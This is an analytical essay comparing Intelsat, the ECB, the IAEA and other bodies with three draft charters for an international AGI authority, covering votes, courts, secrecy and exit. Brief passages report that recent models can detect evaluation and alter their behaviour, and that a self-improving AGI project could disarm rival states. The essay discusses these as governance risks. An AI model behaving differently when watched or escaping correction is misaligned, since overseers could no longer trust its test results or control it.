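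Fibre-optic cables and private satellite companies later competed with Intelsat for its best routes. The United States had authorised rival systems in the 1980s, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company on terms that encouraged competition. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company registered in Bermuda, and its former investors became shareholders. More than 140 member governments had to approve the change, but only the US Congress had enough economic power to set the terms.

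The governments kept a small treaty organisation, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the company's public obligations. The company had to maintain worldwide coverage, give users access without discrimination, and keep serving countries that depended heavily on its satellites, with some protection on price and capacity. ITSO could monitor these obligations and take disputes to arbitration, but it did not own the satellites or choose the company's directors. Private equity funds bought the company in 2005. After that, a government worried about its connection to the outside world had to rely on a contract instead of the vote it once had.

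### For and against votes by investment

The strongest argument for weighted votes is that the leading state might otherwise stay out. In the 1960s the United States could have kept its satellites under American control and sold the service abroad. Guaranteed control made a common system acceptable to it, and the partners got part ownership, a say over the largest decisions and a later chance to renegotiate. Weighting votes by investment also helps prevent deadlock, because those who pay can approve a contract without first persuading governments that have little at stake. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes similar arguments for its preferred model, an "Intelsat for AGI".

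But a state's ability to invest is a poor measure of how much its people have at stake. A poor country had few international telephone calls, so it had a small quota and little influence over a system that might have helped it more than any other country. States outside Intelsat had no vote. Even in member states, telephone officials represented the public, except in the United States, where a company with private shareholders did. This mattered less for satellites than it would for nuclear plants, because a badly chosen satellite would not kill people in countries that had not invested. The more harm a technology can do to outsiders, the weaker the case for weighting votes by investment. Majone's distinction between efficiency and distribution supports the same conclusion, since voting by shares is a reasonable way to choose equipment but a poor way to decide who bears a risk.

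### Why the partners could renegotiate

The date in the interim agreements forced the Americans to negotiate but not to concede much. The partners' main leverage was the ground stations. A satellite could cross the Atlantic without anyone's permission, but Comsat could not connect a call in France unless the French telephone authorities agreed. Washington also wanted a single Western system during the Cold War, and a walkout by the partners would have embarrassed it.

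Rival satellites were a real but limited threat to Intelsat. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and the Soviet Union and its allies founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. But Europe had no reliable launcher then, so France and West Germany had to ask the United States to launch Symphonie. It did so only on condition that they not use the satellites to compete commercially with Intelsat. The 1973 agreements also let members set up separate international systems after consulting Intelsat, which could advise against them but not forbid them.

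The partners' bargaining power in the renegotiation therefore came more from what they could withhold than from any rival system they could build. Rivals mattered more later, when cables, European rockets and private satellites made Intelsat less necessary and helped to push it towards privatisation. The Soviet Union in 1946, by contrast, expected to have its own bomb and saw little reason to accept a minority vote in the meantime. For similar bargaining power, members of a joint AGI project would need something like the partners' ground stations, such as chip-making equipment or data centres that the leading state could not quickly replace. If they handed these over at the start in return for a promise to review the voting rules, they would have little left to bargain with when the review came.

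## What the cases share, where they differ, and how an AGI authority would differ from them

Intelsat's members could renegotiate the founding agreement on a set date, and their ground stations gave them leverage. Few critics of the other bodies have had such a date or comparable leverage. The Atomic Development Authority never existed, so its row in the table describes the American plan for it.

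| Body | Who can change the mandate? | Who appoints and removes? | Who sees the information? | Who can overrule or sue? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, monetary policy | All EU states, by treaty amendment | Heads of government appoint the Executive Board; the Court of Justice can dismiss a member only if the bank asks | Parliament, in hearings; the public, in accounts of meetings | The EU courts; national courts can bind only their own officials | No country can leave only the euro |
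| ECB, bank supervision | EU governments, unanimously | The ECB proposes a chair, Parliament approves, the EU Council appoints | Parliament's committee, partly in confidence; the EU's auditors | The EU courts, often years later | Only countries outside the euro |
| EU financial agencies | Parliament and the EU Council, by ordinary law | The EU Council appoints the chairs, with Parliament's approval | National supervisors and the Commission | The Commission or EU Council, when a bank fails; the EU courts | Any country, by leaving the EU |
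| IAEA | Two-thirds of members, in two stages | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | Member governments; the public, in summaries and leaks | No arbitrator can review a finding of breach; disputes over the Statute go to the International Court of Justice | Any state, at the price of suspicion |
| CERN | The member states | The Council of member states | The Council; anyone can read the safety studies | The Council; courts in member states cannot hear a case | Any member state |
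| ITER | The seven members | The ITER Council | The Council; the French regulator | The French regulator, before critical steps | Any member except the EU, its host |
| Frontex | Parliament and the EU Council, by ordinary law | A board made up mainly of national border officials | The board; EU investigators | The EU courts, in damages claims | A host state can end an operation |
| Atomic Development Authority | Left open | Left open | Governments, through contact over licences | A UN organ; no court | Left open |
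| Intelsat, from 1973 | The member governments | Investors, with votes that followed use | The investors' Board | The Board; the Assembly could mostly only state its views | Any member, and it could help to found a separate system |

The formal voting rule is a poor guide to how hard a mandate is to change. EU governments agreed unanimously on the law for a common bank supervisor little more than a year after deciding to create one, because a banking crisis had frightened them all. Enlarging the IAEA's Board requires the approval of only two-thirds of its members, but they have failed to reach that threshold for 27 years.

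### Five recurring failures

An institution can gain power that nobody gave it. The ECB's mandate concerns prices, yet in the euro crisis it pressed governments over privatisation and wage bargaining. It could do this because no euro country could manage without its lending and no rule listed what it might demand in return. Other bodies lacked that combination. IAEA staff also widened their own task when they began to judge whole countries instead of only checking declared material. But they control nothing that governments need urgently, so they gained discretion over inspections without gaining any over national budgets. ESMA can ban short selling, but the law lists its permitted measures and makes them expire after three months. Intelsat had few competitors in its early years and still gained no hold over its customers' other business, perhaps because it had to charge everyone the same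 rate and so had few favours to withhold.

In most of the cases, the forum that represents voters or the wider membership can ask questions but cannot change the decision. The European Parliament can question the ECB about monetary policy but cannot change it. Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference may request reports from the Board on any part of the agency's work, but it can seldom do more than recommend. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law belongs at national level. If a third of their votes support an objection within eight weeks, the Commission must reconsider the proposal, but may then go ahead unchanged. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the first use of this right, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so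 because governments would not support it.

The imbalance is probably widespread. The forum post *who watches the watchers* describes a hackathon project in which a small team coded 128 arms-control agreements for inspection powers, compliance burdens and the right to contest a finding. Inspection powers and compliance burdens rose almost together, while the right to contest lagged behind both. The evidence is modest because the coding records whether a clause exists, not whether anyone could use it.

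ITER and the ECB's banking supervision partly avoid the problem. The French regulator can refuse to approve ITER's next step, and EU legislators can rewrite most of the rules for banks without deciding individual cases.

Secrecy is the most damaging of the failures because every other check needs information. Members of Parliament who cannot see a bank's file cannot tell whether the supervisor was lenient, and voters cannot punish a minister for giving in to a threat they have not heard about. The ECB is more open about its numbers than its reasons. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) requires a consolidated financial statement every week, but makes the Governing Council's meetings confidential and lets the Council choose whether to publish their outcome. CERN largely avoided this failure because its safety case used published physics, so outsiders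 could look for gaps, although they had no regulator or court to report those gaps to. Where the information is sensitive, it has helped to let someone with no stake in the conclusion read it, as the EU's auditors have done with bank files since 2019.

Unequal votes do most harm when states use them to judge each other. The IAEA's Statute declares the "sovereign equality of all its members" but reserves seats on the Board for the most advanced, some of which are exempt from full inspection. The ECB's Governing Council is closer to equality because its members have one vote each, and its Statute weights votes by capital only for matters such as the bank's capital and profits. Voting rights rotate, however. With 21 countries in the euro, the governors from the five largest share four votes and the other 16 share 11, so a German governor votes 80% of the time and a Maltese one about 69%, although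 the same interest rate applies to every country. Intelsat's votes were far more unequal than the IAEA's, but its members used them to choose satellites, not to judge each other.

Finally, when several institutions share a decision, it can happen that none of them is accountable for it. Frontex and the host state each have grounds to blame the other for a pushback. In the euro crisis, a national central bank granted the emergency loans while the ECB controlled the ceiling on them. The IAEA and the Security Council also divide their work, but in sequence, with the IAEA making a finding and the Council deciding on the consequences. A veto may leave the finding without consequences, but everyone can see who cast it. ITER has the clearest arrangement, with one operator that must satisfy one regulator. The EU made responsibility similarly clear by placing its AI Office inside the Commission, but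 the Office is therefore not independent.

### Why an AGI authority might deserve more independence

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, advances very quickly, comes mainly from private companies, and has had no shared shock like Hiroshima. Hatz replied that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they show which arrangements would not work. Some of the differences favour an AGI authority.

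One difference is the scale of the danger. A central bank's mistakes can ruin people, but a later policy can usually repair some of the damage. Nobody could recall a dangerous model once copies had spread. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries could not contain the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The German Constitutional Court reasoned about CERN's collider that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability that justifies stepping in, and the same reasoning applies here. An authority might therefore have to act on evidence too weak to justify closing a bank. But Bengio also named concentration of power as a major threat, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An authority that prevented misuse by taking control of all the most capable AI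 could itself concentrate power, one of the dangers it was founded to prevent.

Majone's argument about credible promises also fits AI well. A government that has promised to hold back a model will be tempted to relent when a war or a rival's progress makes the model valuable, and other governments will hold back only if they trust it to keep its promise. Companies' promises are weaker still. In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost rated six arrangements on six dimensions and judged AI companies' voluntary commitments to be failing on four, the worst result. He made all the ratings himself and says other analysts might disagree on borderline cases. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways outsiders saw as a weakening, no outside body could demand a justification. The argument from promises is a good reason to stop ministers from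 ordering the authority to exempt their own companies, but a weaker reason to put the rules beyond the reach of every parliament.

The best defence of an AGI authority may be to compare it with whoever would otherwise decide. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026), an opinion article, describes how the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline with an export-control order, then two weeks later allowed its release to about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. European officials complained, but European voters had no influence over either decision. An international authority would at least give other governments a seat from which to object. António Guterres asked for something like this in November, when he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global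 oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if a company built AGI first, the system would by default obey its chief executive or board. If one government built it first, nobody could stop that government from becoming authoritarian, whereas partners in a joint project could resist. The paper also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going on to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80 more. On this argument, a coalition of democracies would secure most of the gain.

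Counting people in this way assumes that they control what their governments' representatives do. Ireland and Greece had governors on the ECB's Council throughout the euro crisis, but this helped their voters very little. Forethought holds these views only weakly, and offers them as considerations for the case where the first AGI project becomes a world government.

### Why the same failures could be worse

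Existing checks often take years, as L-Bank's case and those against Frontex show. At that pace, a court might rule on an AI model that its developer had already replaced twice. Advance approvals and orders that expire avoid this delay, but both depend on someone who can judge the evidence quickly.

The authority's goal would also be vaguer than price stability. The ECB has defined its aim as a number, and lawyers still argued for eight years about which bond purchases served it. Safe AI has no agreed numerical definition. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests limiting a project's oversight board to questions of technical safety to keep it from gaining too much power, but concedes in a footnote that in practice no clear line separates those questions from a system's strategic uses. If a board rules on whether a military model is safe enough to deploy, its ruling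 also affects who gets a weapon.

There is also no agreed measure of success for an AGI authority. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium. Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Rost points out. Hatz cites a more hopeful argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips, which are physical objects. Inspectors could then establish that a company had stayed below a limit on computing power. They would still not know whether the limit was set at the right level, and anyone who obtained a copy of a finished model could run it on uncounted chips.

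A state could leave an inspectorate, but doing so would be dangerous. *Who Watches the Watchers* observes that a state can make itself safer by building a nuclear weapon alone, but cannot escape the shared risk from misaligned AI by abandoning the rules.

If the authority were a joint project with a monopoly, leaving it might achieve nothing. In a scenario Forethought describes, the project's board decides whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then improves itself rapidly, the project could disarm other states and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Members that resigned would still live under the board's decisions, as would countries that had never joined. The scenario requires very fast, sustained progress concentrated in one project, which Forethought considers uncertain but possible.

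Forethought's remedy is an interim agreement like Intelsat's, with a fixed date for renegotiation. But by then the project might need nothing from its members. In that case they would lack the leverage that ground stations gave Intelsat's members, and would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the system.

An AGI authority would probably also have to use AI to test AI, because its staff could not read the results of so many tests themselves. Rost cites findings that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated, with nearly 80% accuracy, and adjust their behaviour. An AI evaluator might miss this, or share the weakness it was looking for. A minister who questioned the staff would then be questioning people who had themselves relied on an AI's results.

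### Rost's framework and the assumption of comparable minds

The last problem is the subject of Rost's first paper. He argues that theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A diligent enough citizen can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion. Theorists have rarely stated the assumption, because it has always been true.

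Rost tests it on an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human institution and governs a limited field, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve the AI, must periodically renew its mandate, and keep all other powers. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. He evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions and treats failure on any one as enough to reject it. He did not assess an international authority run by people, so the last column applies his questions to one.

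| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding for a superintelligent governor | If people run the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can understand and assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory | People could follow the reasons if the authority published them |
| Accountability | It is open, answers questions and faces sanctions | Fails with present techniques | The problems of the ECB and the IAEA |
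| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved | Depends on the treaty and on exit |
| Non-domination | Those affected can contest its power over them | Structural failure; needs new theory | Depends on courts, votes and exit |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels cannot do | Structural failure; better design might help | A similar temptation to expand |
| Institutional resilience | Its failures stay contained | Structural failure; better design might help | A similar danger if it has a monopoly |

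Rost separates two obstacles to understanding an AI. Its reasoning may be opaque because researchers lack the tools to read it, which better tools might fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access. He expects it to be incomprehensible, because limiting an AI to reasoning that people understand would remove the advantage they put it in charge for. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would then all fail, since each depends on people being able to evaluate the governor.

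In human institutions, he says, these checks fail separately. His example is a central bank whose reasoning is obscure but which still answers to legislators who can replace its leaders. This fits the US Federal Reserve much better than the ECB, whose leaders no legislature can remove. Secrecy at the ECB and the IAEA has also weakened several checks at once, with no superhuman mind involved. Rost's companion paper rates the IAEA's accountability "strong", mainly because inspectors can measure nuclear material and the Board can refer a breach to the Security Council. Those are reasons to think the agency holds states to account, but they are little evidence of who holds the agency itself to account.

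Rost himself raises the objection that an AI defined as beyond citizens' understanding is bound to fail, because democratic theory demands reasons that citizens can follow. He answers that the six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the AI's failure exposes an assumption in the theory. This answer is only partly convincing, because mixed results for human institutions do not show that the imaginary AI had a chance of meeting the standard for legitimacy.

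His account of how a governor's field expands is more useful, because it does not depend on superintelligence. Legislatures may hand over more tasks because the governor performs well, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, or its boundaries may be too vague to contain it. The ECB has experienced something like all three. Governments added banking supervision to its work, the euro crisis drew it into national budget policy, and judges disagreed about where monetary policy ends.

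A human authority that oversees AI and an AI that governs raise different problems. The director of a human authority can explain a decision to a minister of similar ability, and better rules on publication, appointment and appeal would make that explanation more useful for holding the director to account. These rules would help much less if the director were a machine whose reasons nobody could follow.

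If the staff adopted an AI's assessment that they could not check, and a council approved it overnight, the AI would in effect have made the decision, even though people signed the order. The Commission's overnight approvals of bank rescues carry a milder form of this risk, since its officials could have understood the valuation if they had had more time. A founding treaty could forbid the authority to act on any finding that its staff cannot explain and test without the system that produced it. The authority would then sometimes have to ignore a correct warning.

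## Draft charters for an AGI authority, tested against the cases

Rules on evidence, publication and appeal matter only if a charter includes them. Three existing drafts are detailed enough to test. Two would stop governments and companies from building superintelligence, and the third would found a joint project to build AGI. Those behind the earliest draft describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law", and Forethought calls its own plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so a missing court may be an oversight. But all three exist so that governments have a text ready if a crisis changes their minds, and governments in a hurry may not add what is missing.

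### The International Superintelligence Agency

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to keep AI development well short of that point.

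The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Member states must ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to the agency beforehand. The agency can refuse or pause reported runs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²². Any larger group of chips must be in a facility that the agency monitors. The ban would have applied to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

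Every member state has one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which sets general policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The UN Security Council's five permanent members hold the other five seats. Each Executive Council member has one vote and none has a veto, so when everyone attends, the five permanent members need three other votes to pass most decisions. Appointing or recalling the director-general takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the five and one ally could keep a director-general whom the other nine want to remove.

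The drafters justify the five seats by arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed from the start without the same five countries. France and China joined that treaty only in 1992, more than 20 years after it took effect, so the precedent is weak. The United States and China have a better claim to seats because of their AI industries. The draft avoids the IAEA's worst inequality, since its training limits bind the five as much as everyone else. But it lets the agency use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and the drafters concede that the treaty could suffer if members thought this unfair.

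If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Council members try to reach consensus for 24 hours, then vote by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep a change in force. This clause is the best in the draft and resembles the limits on ESMA's short-selling bans. But no rule stops the director-general from issuing the same change again on the 31st day, and the agency's separate power to pause a training run has no time limit.

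### The agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworks the ISIA treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded. It keeps the training thresholds but replaces the Conference and the 15-seat Council with a two-member Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, which oversees an expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body. The Council can admit more members, but MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two countries. Both must agree to every Council decision, and either can veto any decision by the staff. Other states that join the agreement may attend Council discussions if invited, but they have no vote.

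Scher and colleagues argue that fewer parties can change the rules faster, and that the United States and China, as rivals, will each trust only their own inspectors. Under their draft, every training run above 10²² operations in any member state would therefore need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Kenyan university planning such a run would depend on two officials who answer to Washington and Beijing.

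The two governing states, the United States and China, could also each block action against themselves. The Council must agree by consensus to a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice) and to any finding that a state has broken the agreement. Baruch wanted to deny offenders this kind of veto in 1946, and no member of the IAEA's Board has one. The drafters rely instead on each country's satellites and spies, and on a clause, also in the ISIA treaty, that allows "Protective Actions" against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. As a last resort, these include military strikes on data centres. The Council reviews each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself over a strike it had ordered.

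Under the US-China agreement, the staff must pass everything they learn to both governments, unfiltered. No other member has a right to this. Details of model tests stay secret unless the director-general thinks that releasing them may reduce the risk of human extinction. At the IAEA, states with good intelligence services can judge a report better than the rest, and the agreement would give the US and China that advantage by law.

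Both drafts also restrict research, because limits on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100 chips to 0.2 after four years. An ordinary computer has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, according to MIRI, so inspectors would by then have to monitor people's homes. The drafters would rather restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do the research.

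The power to restrict research would reach furthest into ordinary life. Member states may not fund, host, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories. The US-China agreement exempts applied work such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Unlike the ISIA treaty, it does not provide for tracking researchers' whereabouts, though it still tracks their employment. In both drafts, the staff can change which research is prohibited, subject to the Council. Researchers can ask the staff to reconsider but cannot appeal to anybody else.

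A state can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. The drafters want to prevent a state from leaving in order to race ahead. Under the US-China agreement, the same rule makes it hard for other members to refuse an amendment, because the United States and China, the two Council members, can amend the text without them. A country that joined under one set of rules could later have to accept different ones or surrender its chips.

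### The arithmetic of an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published its "Intelsat for AGI" plan in January 2026. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which the ISIA treaty bans training. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) preferred Intelsat to CERN or the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI would probably serve mainly commercial purposes.

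The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States holds 52% of the shares and the other eight hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. Half of this 10% is divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are proportional to shares, but only countries can vote.

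With 52%, the United States can carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, including which principles the AI must follow, when to deploy it, how to enforce the agreement, and whether to amend it. If every share votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, which the other eight founders could supply only if they all agreed. But company shares carry no votes, so the American share of the vote depends on who buys the remaining shares.

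| Which shares vote | Voting total | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the 23% on sale | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23%, because companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% |

Once companies own 22 of the 23 points, the United States has exactly two-thirds of the votes (52/78). If unsold shares also carry no votes, it would have 67.5% from the first day. The table has a second row because the plan leaves open whether the shares for countries in good standing carry votes. Those shares would hardly matter on the board anyway, because it has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. If every country were in good standing, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9%.

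The two-thirds rule might therefore not restrain the United States. But the main proposal also requires at least six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, and any four founders could block it. However, the appendix, which contains the draft treaty, requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments signed that text and companies bought the 23%, the United States could amend the treaty alone. Intelsat's founders avoided this problem in 1964 by setting the threshold at the largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, which would be 80% here.

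Forethought adds physical safeguards that do not depend on the voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders consented.

| Question | ISIA treaty | US-China agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
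|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the mandate? | All member states; the Council can change thresholds by majority | The United States and China | Two-thirds of votes, plus six of nine founders in the main proposal; members must agree a new charter within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Who appoints and removes? | The Council, by two-thirds | The United States and China, jointly | The board chooses the company; no rule on a director |
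| Who sees the information? | The staff; all members after a breach | The United States and China; others as the Council decides | No rule |
| Who can overrule or sue? | The Council; no court | The United States or China, by veto; no court | The board, by a vote; no court |
| Who can leave? | Any member that gives up its large chip clusters | Any member that gives up its large chip clusters | No rule |

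### One laboratory, closed overnight

Suppose a public laboratory in Brazil is training a model to diagnose tropical diseases. The authority has approved the run, and the laboratory has broken no rules. At midnight the authority's staff conclude that the model could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and they want the project closed before morning. Brazil has no seat on either Council and owns too few shares for a seat on Forethought's board.

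**Who must be told?** None of the drafts requires anyone to inform the public or the Brazilian parliament. The ISIA's staff are not allowed to tell other member states about a run that breaks no rule, so a mistaken closure would be one of the hardest decisions for outsiders to discover. Under the US-China agreement, both governments would receive everything the staff had. Under Forethought's draft, the board would have to meet if the closure counted as enforcement, which is a major decision. If it counted as withdrawing permission for a training run, which is not on the list of major decisions, the United States could decide alone.

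**Who can see the evidence?** The laboratory has its own code and data, but it has no right to see the tests that led to the order. The two treaties against superintelligence provide only that the staff "may" give officials of member states a summary of the results. Forethought's proposal has no rule on evidence. A Brazilian minister might therefore have to defend the closure to hospitals and voters without knowing the reason for it. Irish ministers in 2010 at least knew the ECB's reasons, because they had its letter.

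**Who can reverse a pause?** The ISIA's staff can lift a pause when they consider the run safe. The Council oversees the staff and could presumably overrule them by majority vote, but the treaty gives states an explicit right to appeal only delays in approving a run. Under the US-China agreement, Brazil would need to persuade either government to veto the order, and that government could ask for something in return, as the United States did when it wanted India's vote against Iran. If the laboratory were in California, the US government could veto the order the same night. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could restore permission by itself.

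Nobody can sue under any of the three draft charters. Brazil could raise a concern with either Council, but that procedure is for disputes between member states, which have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain themselves. The Council that hears the complaint also supervises the staff. The laboratory's employees and patients cannot complain. L-Bank lost its case against the ECB, but judges did examine the ECB's reasons. Brazilian judges might forbid their own officials to enforce the order, as the German Constitutional Court threatened to do with the ECB's bond purchases.

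### The drafters' defences

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they argue that having no agreement would be far more dangerous. A private company, perhaps working with a government, would then probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. An agreement that stops this would give governments time to build better institutions. Scher and colleagues add that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the danger of abuse.

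This is a strong argument for having some authority, but it does not justify denying the authority a court or other members a vote, because adding either would not return the world to an uncontrolled race. The promise of time is also less reassuring if the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as a research field with years of success in making AI safe, but leave the details open. Under their text, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree that the danger had passed.

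Forethought admits that its proposed founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to control by a single country. Its proposal gives the United States control of daily decisions to persuade it to join and to avoid delay. Forethought is more cautious than MIRI in comparing an international project with private development, and lists "concentration and abuse of power" as a disadvantage of such a project compared with well-regulated companies. How much an authority would improve on private development therefore depends on whether governments could regulate the companies well instead.

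Forethought also defends fixed, weighted votes. If each person had one vote, a country could win control after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Both problems are real, but neither justifies giving one country 52% of the votes.

Forethought defends limiting control to democracies by citing a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But opinions about government at home are weak evidence of how a country's delegate would vote on an AI board. The founding list also leaves out large democracies such as India and Brazil.

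### What each remedy would cost

**Expiry dates** would restrict the authority least, since it could still act overnight. The ISIA's 30-day limit could also cover orders to pause a run, with a rule that only the Council can renew an order and must publish its reasons. But a deadlocked Council would let an order lapse while the model was still dangerous, and on a Council of two, either member could cause this by doing nothing. To prevent this, the charter could let the project reopen but keep the dangerous model locked until the Council had voted.

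Auditors with security clearance could read the test results, as the EU's auditors now read bank files. They would not slow an emergency decision, because they would judge it afterwards. The charter should guarantee their access, since the EU's auditors had to fight the ECB for theirs. Each additional reader would make a leak somewhat more likely, and governments would argue about whom to clear. The United States and China would probably resist auditors from other countries, but their agreement already lets each send inspectors into the other's facilities.

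**A court open to individuals** could hear a case from the Brazilian laboratory, or from a researcher whose work the staff had banned. So that the authority could still act quickly, its order would stay in force while the judges considered it. They would have to rule before it expired, far faster than the EU courts ruled on L-Bank. The judges would need their own technical staff and would have to hear some evidence in secret, so the laboratory might lose without learning exactly why. The largest drawback is that governments would be less willing to join, since one that insists on vetoing inspections is unlikely to accept foreign judges. A court with power only over the authority's staff, and not over member states, would be easier to accept and would still cover the overnight closure.

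**Removal with outside consent** would make the director-general answer to a body other than the Council. The ISIA's Conference could confirm the Council's choice, as the European Parliament confirms the ECB's chief bank supervisor, and could also vote to start a removal, which Parliament cannot do. These powers might leave the post vacant for months, and a director-general who needed votes from many states might inspect them less strictly. The US-China agreement has no outside body that could give consent, so its founders would first have to create one.

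**A parliamentary assembly** would need power over the rules to be worth creating, since the European Parliament's questions alone changed little at the ECB. The assembly could approve the thresholds and the categories of restricted research at least once a year, and leave emergency changes to the director-general. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), prepared for the Future of Life Institute, proposes a General Assembly with inclusive representation and a commission on ethics and equity, under the UN.

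An assembly would need to revise thresholds often. Christoph includes training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations, among the technical markers of AGI, but training DeepSeek-V3 took about 35 times as many operations, and it is not AGI. The organisation he proposes would also take five to seven years to become fully operational, which is slow for an emergency. A parliamentary assembly would have difficulty with China, whose voters do not choose between competing parties. China's delegates would probably follow their government, and a rule that delegations include elected opponents of their governments as well as supporters might keep China out.

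**A separate inspector** matters most for Forethought's plan, because the project would build AGI and share in the profits while also deciding whether its members may train large models that compete with its own. It would also judge its own safety, under a policy that its shareholders adopt by supermajority. An outside inspector able to refuse permission, as ITER's regulator can, would need access to the model's weights, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. Each refusal could also reduce the lead over competitors that Forethought wants the project to have, and would limit the daily control that is supposed to persuade the United States to join.

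An agency like the ISIA could serve as that inspector. Its treaty lets two-thirds of the Council allow larger training runs for activities that the director-general considers safe, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. But the United States would have to submit its own project to a Council where it had one of 15 votes, and to a director-general it could not remove alone.
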